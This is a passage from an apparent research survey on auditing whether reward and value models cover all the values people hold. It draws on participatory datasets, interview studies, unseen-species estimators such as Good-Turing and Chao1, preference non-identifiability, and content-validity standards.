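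The further step is to test the reward model directly and then establish that it influenced the chatbot. For the gun-control question, a researcher could write an answer that covers all six views, then make six more versions, each with neutral text of the same length in place of one view. If s is the reward model's score, the effect of including view v is

effect(v) = s(full answer) − s(answer without v)

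averaged over many wordings. An effect near zero means that the reward model gives no credit for including that view, and a negative effect means that it penalises including it.

The researcher would also have to measure the chatbot's coverage before and after training with that reward model. If the chatbot already omitted the view before training, the reward model at most failed to repair the gap. If coverage fell during training even though the reward model favoured the view, some other part of the training is probably responsible. Mundada and colleagues left this before-and-after comparison to future work, so their results don't establish that preference training causes chatbots to drop opinions the user opposes.

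Even a negative effect does not necessarily mean that the reward model lacks the value behind a view. People may prefer a short, direct answer to one that describes six opinions, and a reward model that scores the longer answer lower could be predicting their choices correctly. Researchers should also score pairs of one-sided answers, such as one for stricter gun laws and one for gun rights, matched for length and tone. If the scores are equal on average, the issue may have no effect on the reward model's scores, or opposite preferences may have cancelled out in its training. If one side reliably scores higher, the reward model covers the dimension but not the lower-scoring viewpoint.

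## Open-ended methods for finding concerns nobody listed

OvertonBench let participants state their own views, but only on questions that researchers had chosen. To find concerns they haven't thought of, researchers have to either let people raise them or search for them in what people already say to chatbots. Either way, the concerns they find depend on what people see before they answer and on how researchers sort the answers.

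### Criteria written by a crowd

For *CoVal*, an OpenAI dataset, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries what they wanted from a chatbot's answers to sensitive questions, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each question, people ranked four answers. They then rated six criteria that an answer might meet, on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, or roughly 15 per prompt.

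People saw the six suggestions before writing anything. Someone who has just rated "present arguments for and against" may write a variation on it, or feel that the list already covers the important points. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have anchored people. The prompts were also limiting. OpenAI built them around twelve principles in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, so a concern that none of the prompts brought to mind was unlikely to appear.

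Only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. For example, one criterion for an answer about polygyny in rural Senegal was to include relevant Islamic context. If a participant wrote that, the ratings don't show whether it was one person's preference or something most people would have supported once they saw it.

To score an answer, the researchers add up the criteria it meets, with each one contributing

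average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

About 17 people worked on each prompt. A suggestion that 16 people rated has a weight of 2, while one that only its author rated has a weight of 1. A suggestion that only its author rated, with a score of 10, therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average. This gives unusual concerns a fair amount of influence, but opposite ratings of the same suggestion cancel out.

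Language models filtered out criteria that they classified as unclear, too subjective or largely irrelevant to the prompt. This removes entries like "+1", but it may also remove concerns that nobody expected, because these can look irrelevant.

### Cutting 15 criteria to four

Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter version of the dataset. They used language models and human review to merge similar criteria and keep up to four per prompt, favouring non-conflicting criteria with the highest average ratings. For the polygyny question, the short list has criteria for a neutral tone, factual economic advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but none for Islamic context.

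To test both versions, 982 people ranked three answers to each of a selection of prompts. The full lists matched the crowd's average ranking on 75% of pairs of answers, and the short lists matched it on 76%. Both versions predicted individual choices correctly a little over 60% of the time.

This result is weak evidence that the missing criteria didn't matter, because the test could hardly have shown that they did. It measures agreement with the crowd, and dropping a minority's concern can improve that agreement when the concern conflicts with what most people want. Suppose 16 of 17 people prefer the shorter of two answers, and one prefers the longer because it explains the religious background. The crowd's ranking puts the shorter answer first. A list without the religious criterion can predict that ranking perfectly, and adding the criterion can only leave the prediction unchanged or make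 it wrong.

The choice of answers limited the test further. All three were versions of the answer that the original participants had liked best. One was the original, one incorporated as many as three criteria from the full list, and one aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. The three may not have differed on many of the discarded criteria. On the four original answers, whose scores were more spread out, the full lists matched the crowd on 61% of pairs and the short lists on 58%. The discarded criteria may therefore have carried some information, although the people who ranked those answers had also supplied the criteria.

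A better test would use answers that differ on a discarded criterion, and report the results separately for the people who had proposed it.

When OpenAI used public input to revise its Model Spec in August 2025, it focused on preferences "shared across the crowd". That is a sensible way to write rules for everyone, but it filters out many of the concerns that an audit for omissions is meant to find.

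### Principles drafted by the public

For the earlier *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and let them vote on each other's suggestions. Anthropic was already using a constitution, or list of principles, to train its models, and the researchers wanted to see what the public would put in one.

The researchers started the discussion with 21 statements of their own, because people in pilots without examples were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. Participants then had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Showing people examples may still narrow what they suggest.

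Participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which moderators kept 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution couldn't satisfy, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That request may be useless as a training principle, but it is still evidence of something a person cares about.

Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

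score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement with 85% support in both groups would just miss it, at 0.7225. More than half the statements fell below it. The researchers chose the cutoff to give the public's constitution 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, so the length of Anthropic's list determined how many of the public's concerns were included.

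About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and easy-to-understand answers. It also included making answers accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities, while Anthropic's version discouraged discrimination but had no specific focus on accessibility. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

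Voting lets people support a concern they wouldn't have raised themselves, as the accessibility principle shows. But a concern that others reject still disappears. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula offers some protection because either of the two groups can block a statement, but a minority of one in twenty can't block anything and needs other people's votes to get its own statements in.

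*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, which would keep lasting disagreements on record. The contested provisions might be the most useful to someone looking for omissions.

People also mention different things when comparing answers than when thinking about AI in general. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) searched two sets of texts for keywords on six themes. The first set was the reasons annotators gave for preferring one answer to another in HelpSteer2, a preference dataset. The second was PRISM participants' general statements about how AI should behave, written before they talked to any of the chatbots.

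| Theme | Reasons for preferring an answer | General statements about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

Fairness came up about 16 times as often in the general statements. Different people wrote the two sets of texts, which may account for some of the gap, but Bell and colleagues give a good reason to expect a gap anyway. If both answers are fair, nobody will cite fairness as a reason for preferring one. Asking people to explain their choices therefore still misses values on which the responses never differ, but a general question can reveal them. One PRISM participant answered such a question by naming user privacy as one of the most important principles.

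Bell and colleagues combined both kinds of text to generate a constitution of ten principles. Of 51 people surveyed, 41 personally preferred it to one inferred from choices alone. But the method groups similar statements on the assumption that each group will represent at least three. It then favours the groups whose members are most alike, so a concern that only one person raised is unlikely to appear in the constitution.

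### Interviews with follow-up questions

An interviewer can ask what lies behind a person's first answer. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, a version of the company's chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 70 languages. It asked everyone the same questions and adapted its follow-ups to their replies. Many people began by talking about productivity, but described other priorities when the interviewer asked what greater productivity would make possible. One office worker in Colombia valued being more efficient because it had given them time to cook with their mother.

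A sample this large also picks up less common concerns. Only 3% of people mentioned harm to children and vulnerable groups, but that is more than 2,000 people. Each OvertonBench question was answered by 60 participants, and 3% of 60 would be about two people.

An open question captures only the concerns that come to mind, so a low percentage doesn't mean that few people care. On average, people raised 2.3 concerns, and 22% raised jobs and the economy. In a separate survey, the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), 51,993 Americans were given a list of 20 possible harms, and 64% said they worried about job loss. The samples and questions differed too much to attribute the whole gap to the list. Researchers could use open questions to discover concerns, then add those concerns to a closed list to find out how many people share them.

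Sorting answers into categories can also hide unusual concerns. Claude assigned each person's main hope for AI to one of nine categories. These cover 98.9% of people, and the rest expressed no particular hope, so Claude must have put any unusual hope in a common category. The interviewer also asked about hopes first and then about developments that would go against them, which may have steered people away from unrelated worries.

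### Values in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) looked for values in conversations with Claude, without asking anyone about them. It used a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A language model picked out the 308,210 in which the answer depended on subjective judgment, and another described the values in each conversation in labels of one to four words. The study counted values that Claude's answers stated or implied, but counted only the values users stated directly, to protect their privacy.

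| | Claude | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Different labels | 3,307 | 2,483 |
| Average number per conversation | 4.0 | 1.48 |
| Conversations with none | 1.4% | 54.9% |
| Most common label | Helpfulness (23.4%) | Authenticity (3.8%) |

Claude's five most common values made up about 24% of all mentions of its values. Three-quarters of the labels for its values, including "filial piety" and "national security", each appeared in less than 0.04% of conversations, or fewer than about 125. All ten of Schwartz's basic values seemed to have a counterpart among the labels, which also included values such as "logical coherence" that few established frameworks contain.

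There are fewer distinct values than labels. The ten most common labels for users include both "clarity" and "clear communication", and both "accuracy" and "precision". Huang and colleagues grouped Claude's 3,307 labels into 266 clusters, then 26, then five. They also deleted any label that appeared in only one or a few conversations. This protects users, but it discards the rarest concerns and the counts needed to estimate how many values remain unseen.

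The values Claude expresses are only indirect evidence of what people care about. "Helpfulness" probably tops the list because Anthropic trained Claude to be helpful. Other values come from the task or the user. In supportive conversations where the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one 20.1% of the time. When Claude refuses a request, it often expresses values opposed to the user's, such as harm prevention. If Claude's training had left out something people care about, Claude would rarely express it, so the list could be missing the same concern an auditor was trying to find.

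The users' values are more direct evidence, but they are incomplete. Huang and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion. The person says they want everyone to come and the family to grow closer. The method would record "family bonds" but not an unstated concern that some relatives can't afford the resort. A stated value may also apply only to the task at hand. "Authenticity" came up most often when people wanted help with marketing, fiction or career materials, where it may describe how they wanted the text to sound.

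The labels are still a good source of candidates. A developer could take the labels missing from existing reference sets and test a reward model on each with paired answers.

### People affected by someone else's chatbot

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a former colleague's home address and gets it. The user may be pleased, but the colleague never sees the answer. A reward model trained on users' choices could reflect everything those users care about and still miss the concerns of the person most affected.

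In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents. Most harmed people or organisations that hadn't used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. The researchers compared the incidents with existing lists of AI harms and found one missing, which they call "overburdening ecosystems". For example, several magazines closed their online submission portals after AI-generated work overwhelmed their editors. A survey of people satisfied with a chatbot's fiction probably wouldn't have revealed this harm.

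Li and colleagues expect incident reports to over-represent sensational cases and largely omit harms that build up slowly, such as environmental damage. The group found to bear the most harm also depends on which incidents researchers include. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found that most of them harmed the person using the system. In the data for *AI Harmonics* (2025), users and vulnerable groups suffered the most harms.

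Stakeholder mapping means listing everyone a system might affect, ideally before it harms anyone. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model that helps doctors take notes but also affects patients, families, caregivers, insurers and hospital administrators. To choose among them, the paper suggests considering who has little say in the design and who is most likely to be harmed, including in the long term, though it offers no formula.

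*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) sets out four criteria for identifying stakeholders: power, legitimacy, urgency and harm. Giving weight to power could be a mistake in a search for neglected concerns, since the people who hold them often have little power.

Language models can draft these lists. In an example from *ECHO* (2025), a model listed the people affected by a system for screening job applicants and included the applicants' families. However, the prompt contained a sample list for a bank's system that already mentioned applicants' family and friends, so the model may just have followed the sample. Even a complete list only identifies who is affected, and someone still has to find out what those people care about.

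### Recruiting people whom user samples miss

The most direct way to find out what worries people who don't use AI is to ask them. The Public Record survey included non-users, and 70% of them worried about job loss, compared with 54% of people who use AI at work every day. A sample of only users would have understated this concern. But the survey used a fixed list of harms, so it couldn't reveal an unlisted worry that only non-users had. *Collective Constitutional AI* let people write their own statements, but it excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded many people. Huang and colleagues recommend spending more time on education and discussion in communities with little experience of AI.

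General samples also contain few people from small groups. A national sample of 1,000 would include about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. Recruiting 100 members of the group through a charity would reveal much more about their concerns, though people in contact with a charity may not be typical.

People sometimes miss effects on themselves that others close to them notice. In Anthropic's interviews, 24% of teachers reported seeing signs that AI was weakening people's ability to think, compared with 16% of students. Teachers may see what students miss, or they may observe more people.

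Research on children relies heavily on this kind of proxy. The Public Record survey starts at age 16, and *Collective Constitutional AI* included only adults. Parents and teachers can report harms to children, but their priorities may differ from a child's. A 13-year-old might care most about keeping her chatbot conversations private from her parents, who are unlikely to consider that a priority.

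### Language models and advocates as proxies

Some researchers use language models to stand in for the people affected. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) had models judge risks from the perspectives of different stakeholders in medicine, self-driving cars and fraud detection. The judgments differed significantly by perspective. This could help researchers decide whom to consult, but the method compares reactions to the same risks, so it is better suited to finding disagreements than to finding risks nobody has listed. It also shows only what a model predicts people would think.

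Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had AI agents interview simulated people and then represent them in policy discussions. In 1,000 open-ended discussions about how to govern groups of AI agents, the representatives produced some new ideas, including rules modelled on protections for human whistleblowers. But the simulated people were easily satisfied, and their representatives always agreed at the earliest opportunity. This is a serious weakness in a method for finding neglected concerns, because real people might have objected.

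To create lasting disagreement, the researchers dropped the open-ended format and had the agents divide a budget among four fixed priorities. Agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative then had more influence. So a group could lose influence because of its agent's instructions, even if its concerns were just as important.

Anthis and colleagues also ran the budget exercise with 746 real people. Participants preferred having an agent represent them over giving their input to a single AI system, but most preferred to join the discussion themselves. The researchers recommend using agents to amplify what people say rather than to replace people.

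Future people and animals can't join a discussion, so they need a proxy to speak for them. Developers can check a proxy for patients by asking some patients whether it got their concerns right. For animals, they can look at behaviour and signs of stress. These may show suffering, but may show little about the indirect effects of a chatbot's advice, such as a change in how people farm. No such check exists for people who haven't been born. Their proxy, whether a person or a language model, can only express what people today think they will want.

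## Whether completeness can be measured

When researchers stop collecting people's concerns, the list they have doesn't show how much is still missing. Ecologists have the same problem with species. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) recounts how, in the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he might find if he returned to British Malaya, where he had spent two years trapping butterflies. Statisticians have since learned to estimate that number from the sample itself, which is the best reason to think that researchers could measure how complete a list of values is.

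### Estimating what a sample missed

The most useful clue to how much a sample leaves out is how many things appear in it only once. If many do, others are probably missing by chance, but if nearly everything appears many times, the next thing found will probably be one already in the sample.

The missing mass is the probability that the next item belongs to a kind nobody has seen yet. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, compare it to the chance that the next ball drawn from an urn will have a new colour. The standard estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

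missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of items in the sample and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. To see why this works, remove one item at random and look for another of its kind in the rest of the sample. There is none if the item was the only one of its kind, which happens with probability f₁/n. The removed item stands in for the next one someone might collect.

Suppose researchers ask people what they care about in a chatbot's answers and record 1,000 mentions of 120 distinct values, 40 of which appear only once. The missing mass, which is the share of further mentions expected to name a new value, is estimated at 40/1,000, or 4%. Lee and Böhme cite a limit that puts the error of this estimate at no more than 0.2 percentage points on average for a sample this size, though the error in any one sample could be larger.

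Missing mass measures how often new values would come up, not how many there are. For the number, ecologists often use Chao1, which also needs f₂, the number of kinds that appear exactly twice:

unseen kinds ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

In the example this is 1,600/30, or about 53, which gives a total of at least 173 values. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to music, points out that a minimum for the total implies a maximum for coverage. The 120 values the researchers have found are therefore at most 69% of the total, even though new values should account for only 4% of further mentions.

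*Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that the formula, applied to expected counts, can't exceed the expected number of unseen kinds. The formula is accurate when all kinds are equally common and too low when they aren't. For example, if half of 200 values each come up once on average in a sample and the other half come up a tenth as often, then on average 127 values won't appear at all, 46 will appear once and 19 will appear twice. From these counts, the formula gives only about 56 unseen values.

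Researchers can also use these methods to make forecasts, which are easier to test than most other claims about the completeness of a list of values. For a new sample r times the size of the first, the Good-Toulmin formula that Eriksson analyses predicts r·f₁ − r²·f₂ + r³·f₃ − … new kinds. Another 100 mentions should therefore add 4 − 0.15, or about 3.9, new values. If they added 20, something would be wrong with the method or the sample.

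Researchers have used the same tools on related problems. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a language model's answers to a prompt could have. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies both missing mass and Chao1 to units of language-model output. No published study appears to have applied either method to a value model.

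If someone estimated the total number of human values, the estimate would show how complete the reference set is, but the model would still need its own tests. Suppose a reward model responds to 96 of the 120 known values, or 80%, and the true total is 173. The model might respond to all, some or none of the 53 unlisted values, so its coverage of the full set could be anywhere from 55% (96/173) to 86% (149/173).

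### Deciding what counts as one value

Whether "clarity" and "clear communication" count as one value or two depends on who sorts the answers, whereas a butterfly's species doesn't depend on what the collector writes down. If the researchers in the example merged near-synonyms, they might end up with 90 distinct values, 10 of which appear once and 10 twice.

| | Labels kept separate | Near-synonyms merged |
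|---|---|---|
| Distinct values | 120 | 90 |
| Values seen once | 40 | 10 |
| Values seen twice | 15 | 10 |
| Missing mass | 4% | 1% |
| Minimum total by Chao1 | 173 | 95 |
| Maximum share of values found | 69% | 95% |
| New values expected in the next 100 mentions | 3.9 | 0.9 |

Both columns describe the same 1,000 mentions. A developer could make the list look nearly complete just by merging more labels.

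Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic. They estimated the total number of items for each set in two ways, first by extrapolating the decline in new items from person to person, and then by using the overlap between people's lists. With the second method, if one person names 15 illnesses and another names 31, with five in common, the estimated total is 15 × 31 / 5 = 93.

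Thirty-three people named 62 kinds of fruit, and the overlap method gave an estimated total of 73. Thirty-six people named 151 characteristics of a good leader, and the estimated total was 261 by the first method and 1,165 by the second. Almost everyone named apples, but only a third of people named the most common leadership trait, being a good listener. Lists of values are much more like the leadership lists. The estimates probably also depend on how the researchers separated the items. In one set of answers about good teams, "communication" and "open-communication" were separate items and tied for second place.

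Labeling errors can have the same effect as careless sorting. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) warns that researchers now count values using software that labels them in text, although the usual accuracy scores don't measure whether the counts are right. Suppose the software mislabels ten of the 1,000 mentions in the merged sample, each with a different label that appears nowhere else. This 1% error rate doubles the number of values seen once to 20 and quadruples the estimated number of unseen values from 5 to 20.

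Researchers can best answer this objection by fixing the rule for merging before they count and publishing results for both a coarse and a fine sorting. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* reports missing mass at two levels of detail. It treats the results as upper limits because its method counts many paraphrases as separate units, which makes new units look more common than they are.

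A value model also allows a practical test of whether two labels name the same value. The labels should stay separate if two responses could differ on one but not the other, and people would care about the difference. "Clarity" and "clear communication" would probably merge. Equality and proportionality would stay separate, because an answer can recommend rewards that match merit but are unequal. The test still requires judgment, since someone can nearly always invent a finer distinction, but it bases the sorting on mistakes a reward model could make.

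Missing mass is also the safer of the two estimates, because merging the labels in the example divides it by four but divides the estimated number of unseen values by more than ten.

### What the sample could reach

Both estimates assume that the next mention will come from the same source as the others. If all 1,000 mentions came from American adults answering one question in English, the 4% is the chance of hearing something new from another such adult answering the same question, and it can't be used to predict what people in rural Senegal would say.

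Eriksson gives an extreme case in which every animal lives in a single cave, so an expedition discovers all of them or none. Until someone finds the cave, the sample gives no indication of how many species are inside. The values of a group that researchers have never interviewed may be a little like the species in that cave.

A milder version occurs within a sample. Butterflies of the same species cluster together, so Eriksson treats each day's catch, rather than each butterfly, as an independent draw. People's concerns cluster too. Someone who has thought hard about animal welfare might contribute 15 values that nobody else mentions. In the example, those would be 15 of the 40 values seen once, and without that person the missing mass would be 25/985, or 2.5%.

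Counting people instead of mentions fixes this. If 200 people took part and 40 values each came from only one person, the next person should add 40/200, or 0.2, new values on average. This estimate holds no matter how closely related one person's answers are, provided the next person comes from the same population.

Reaching other populations takes fieldwork, which the estimates can help direct. Researchers could calculate a separate estimate for each group they interview and spend more time with groups whose members keep adding values. They could also leave one group out, predict how many new values its members will add, and compare the prediction with the actual number. A prediction that fell far short would show that the estimate doesn't extend to groups like that one.

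### Rare values that matter

Missing mass weights every mention equally, so a mention of bullet points counts as much as a mention of a child's safety. Weller and colleagues recommend that interviewers aim for the most salient items instead of all of them. In their data, samples of ten people produced 95% of the most salient items when people listed everything they could think of, but only 53% when each person gave three answers. This is a good reason to ask follow-up questions. But they measured salience by the share of people who mentioned an item, so an auditor who followed their advice would ignore the values that few people mention.

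That could be dangerous, because an optimiser can push an omitted value to its lowest level no matter how rarely people mention it. People may also fail to mention a value because they take it for granted. Few would think to say that a chatbot shouldn't give their address to a stranger.

Researchers can correct for importance when people do mention a value. Suppose each person rates how much each concern matters on a scale from 0 to 10. If the 40 values seen once have an average rating of 9 and all 1,000 mentions average 6, the missing share weighted by importance is

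(40 × 9) / (1,000 × 6) = 6%

The weighted figure is higher than 4%, which would suggest that the values still missing matter more than the typical one.

A single mention of a value is also too little to train on. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing to situations that appear in a system's data too rarely for it to handle reliably, and the same idea works for values. In the general form of the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next mention repeats a value seen exactly once is 2f₂/n, or 3% in the example. Together with the 4% for new values, this means about 7% of further mentions would concern values that appear at most once in the data.

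No weighting can help with values so rare that they never appear in the sample. A value that accounts for one mention in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. Rajaraman and colleagues note that counting every category is an ill-posed problem because there might be any number of extremely rare ones. Theorists get around this by assuming a minimum frequency. Any claim to have counted all human values relies on a similar assumption, even if it is unstated.

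### Values that change

A list can also become incomplete after someone finishes it. *The Practical and Social Functioning (PSF) scale* (2024) describes a questionnaire about the daily lives of people with serious mental illness. Its developers rated its comprehensiveness as doubtful because concepts such as internet and social media use had emerged since they designed it. A list of what people want from chatbots would probably become outdated faster.

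Researchers can date the estimate, repeat the sampling later, and compare the result with the forecast to detect change. If they expect about four new values in the next 100 mentions but find 15 in 100 mentions sampled a year later, either people's concerns have changed or the two samples differ in some other way.

Changes that the AI system causes are harder to deal with. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people's preferences adapt to what is available, and that a system trying to satisfy current preferences may shift them in undesirable ways. If people stop expecting a chatbot to respect their religion because it never does, they may stop mentioning religion when researchers ask what they care about. Measured coverage would then rise even though the chatbot hadn't improved. To detect this, researchers would need to include people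 who don't use the system, or compare the results with a list of what people cared about before its release.

### Why behaviour fits any set of values

A more basic objection applies to every method that infers values from what people do, including the choices used to train reward models. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which specifies how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the rewards into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, so every pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π fits the evidence.

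Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. They prove this by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are.

Suppose someone always keeps a friend's address private. At least three explanations fit.

| Reward for keeping it private | Reward for revealing it | Planner | What the person values |
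|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Picks the action with the higher reward | Privacy |
| 0 | 0 | Keeps it private whatever the rewards | Nothing |
| −1 | 1 | Picks the action with the lower reward | Having the address revealed |

More observation can't rule any of these out, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. But a reward model's coverage depends on which of the three is correct. A model that ignores privacy has a gap under the first explanation, while under the second there is nothing for it to leave out.

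Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards together. Any planner and rewards that fit the person's behaviour can generate it, so the program describing them can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The second explanation consists of little more than that shortest program and an instruction to ignore rewards, so it is among the simplest available. The third is about as simple as the first because it only reverses the signs of both the planner and the rewards.

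An explanation that people would find reasonable probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of someone's values would have to state how strong that effect is for each kind of purchase. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable explanation needs a longer program, but they don't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation look short.

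Asking people about their values doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Answering a question is also behaviour, and the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Researchers could build such "normative assumptions" into their methods. The Bradley-Terry formula already contains the assumption that the response people choose more often is the better one.

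Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more realistic assumption, resource rationality, under which many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time, memory and attention. A hurried choice between two long answers would then count for less than one made after careful thought. They suggest this may be enough to separate people's preferences from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply.

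Either way, the theorem rules out only measures of completeness that assume nothing about how people choose. An auditor can still make a claim that depends on such an assumption, for example that a model includes every value people reveal in their considered choices. Others can then dispute the assumption about which choices count as considered.

### What researchers mean by values

Stating such assumptions requires an account of what a value is, and alignment researchers rarely give one. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, although 90% treated values as measurable. In 82% of the papers, preferences stood in for values, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant.

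The sample is somewhat dated and narrow. It covers papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers, so it leaves out recent work such as OvertonBench, which defines its reference set explicitly. The ratings also involved a lot of judgment. Raters agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but only 53% of the time on whether its idea of values was thin or thick.

In philosophy, a thin concept such as "good" or "preferable" expresses little beyond approval, while a thick concept such as "discreet", "cruel" or "humorous" also describes what it applies to. Smart and colleagues also draw on anthropology, calling an account of values thin if it is purely instrumental and calculative, and thick if it describes values as part of the social setting in which people hold them. They rated 66% of the papers as thin and 3% as thick, but these figures are uncertain because agreement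 between raters was low.

The distinction matters because a reward model gives a score without a reason, which is about as thin as a judgment can be. To cover discretion, the model must give indiscreet answers lower scores, and what counts as indiscreet depends on the situation. A nurse who tells a patient's surgeon about an allergy is doing her job, but she would be wrong to tell the patient's employer. A model that penalises answers that contain home addresses but ignores such cases is responding only to something associated with discretion, yet a checklist might still mark discretion as covered.

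Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a similar objection to treating values as features of a text. Judging whether an action is helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person is trying to achieve and whether the action contributes to it. Tests of coverage should therefore include situations in which a value applies in an unfamiliar way.

They also argue that a single score misrepresents some choices even when it includes every relevant value. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. A reward model has to rank one above the other or give them the same score, so it can't represent this view even if it responds to both freedom and security.

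### Completeness within a stated domain

Psychologists who design tests face a similar problem, since no exam can contain every question about arithmetic. They have developed a position between claiming completeness and giving up on measuring it.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick describes two ways a test can fail. Construct under-representation means the test leaves out important parts of what it is supposed to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means something else affects the scores, as when a history exam penalises slow readers. For a value model, the first corresponds to low coverage and the second to what Wu and Bodhwani would call low validity. Messick uses "validity" more broadly, to mean how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of the scores.

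Whether something is irrelevant depends on what the test is for. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which may be a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader ability that American teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, tone might be irrelevant to a reward model that judges medical accuracy but essential to one that judges how to deliver bad news.

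Validity in Messick's sense requires "a compelling argument that the available evidence justifies the test interpretation and use", so no single number can establish it. When one kind of evidence is unavailable, the argument has to rely more on other kinds.

Medical researchers have a standard procedure for part of this. *COSMIN methodology for evaluating the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures* (Terwee, Prinsen and colleagues, 2018) gives criteria for judging questionnaires about patients' health. The items must be relevant, comprehensive and comprehensible, according to the summary in *Content validity of mobility measures in arthrogryposis multiplex congenita* (2025). The evaluator judges them for a stated concept and group of patients, so a questionnaire could be comprehensive for adults but have serious gaps for children.

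Interview researchers can state their claims of completeness in the same way. *Applying a mixed methods design to test saturation for qualitative data* (2020) distinguishes all possible themes, the themes relevant to the research question, and the themes that have come up so far. The interviews are complete when the last two sets match. Nobody can check this directly because the full set of relevant themes is unknown, but the definition makes clear what a claim of completeness means.

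A developer could make a claim of this kind about a reward model, limited to advice on workplace conflicts for adults in Brazil and India in 2026. The evidence could include interviews with employees and managers, the rule for merging their answers, an estimate of how many new concerns the next person would raise, and, for each known concern, tests on pairs of responses that differ on it. If a reader objected that the developer had interviewed no domestic workers, the developer would have to interview some or narrow the claim.

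Under this approach, a developer could choose a domain small enough to guarantee a good result. The domain should match how people use the system, which for a general-purpose chatbot may include almost anything. Developers would then need many separate arguments, which would still leave some uses uncovered.

Researchers often don't check whether a measure is complete, even in fields with an accepted standard for doing so. *Measuring bonding or attachment in the parent-infant-relationship* (2020) reviewed 65 studies of questionnaires for parents. Only 15 of the studies evaluated content validity, and none evaluated comprehensiveness.

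### Norms for a role instead of a complete list

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would question the goal of a complete model of human values. They argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, just as people expect a pharmacist to meet professional standards without knowing everything a customer cares about. They also argue that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these norms.

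They argue that preferences make a poor target because people construct them from deeper values and reasons, and because they vary with context and change over time. They also argue that developers already train towards norms, whatever developers call them. People who compare responses for RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than what they would want for themselves, so their choices are evidence of how to apply a standard.

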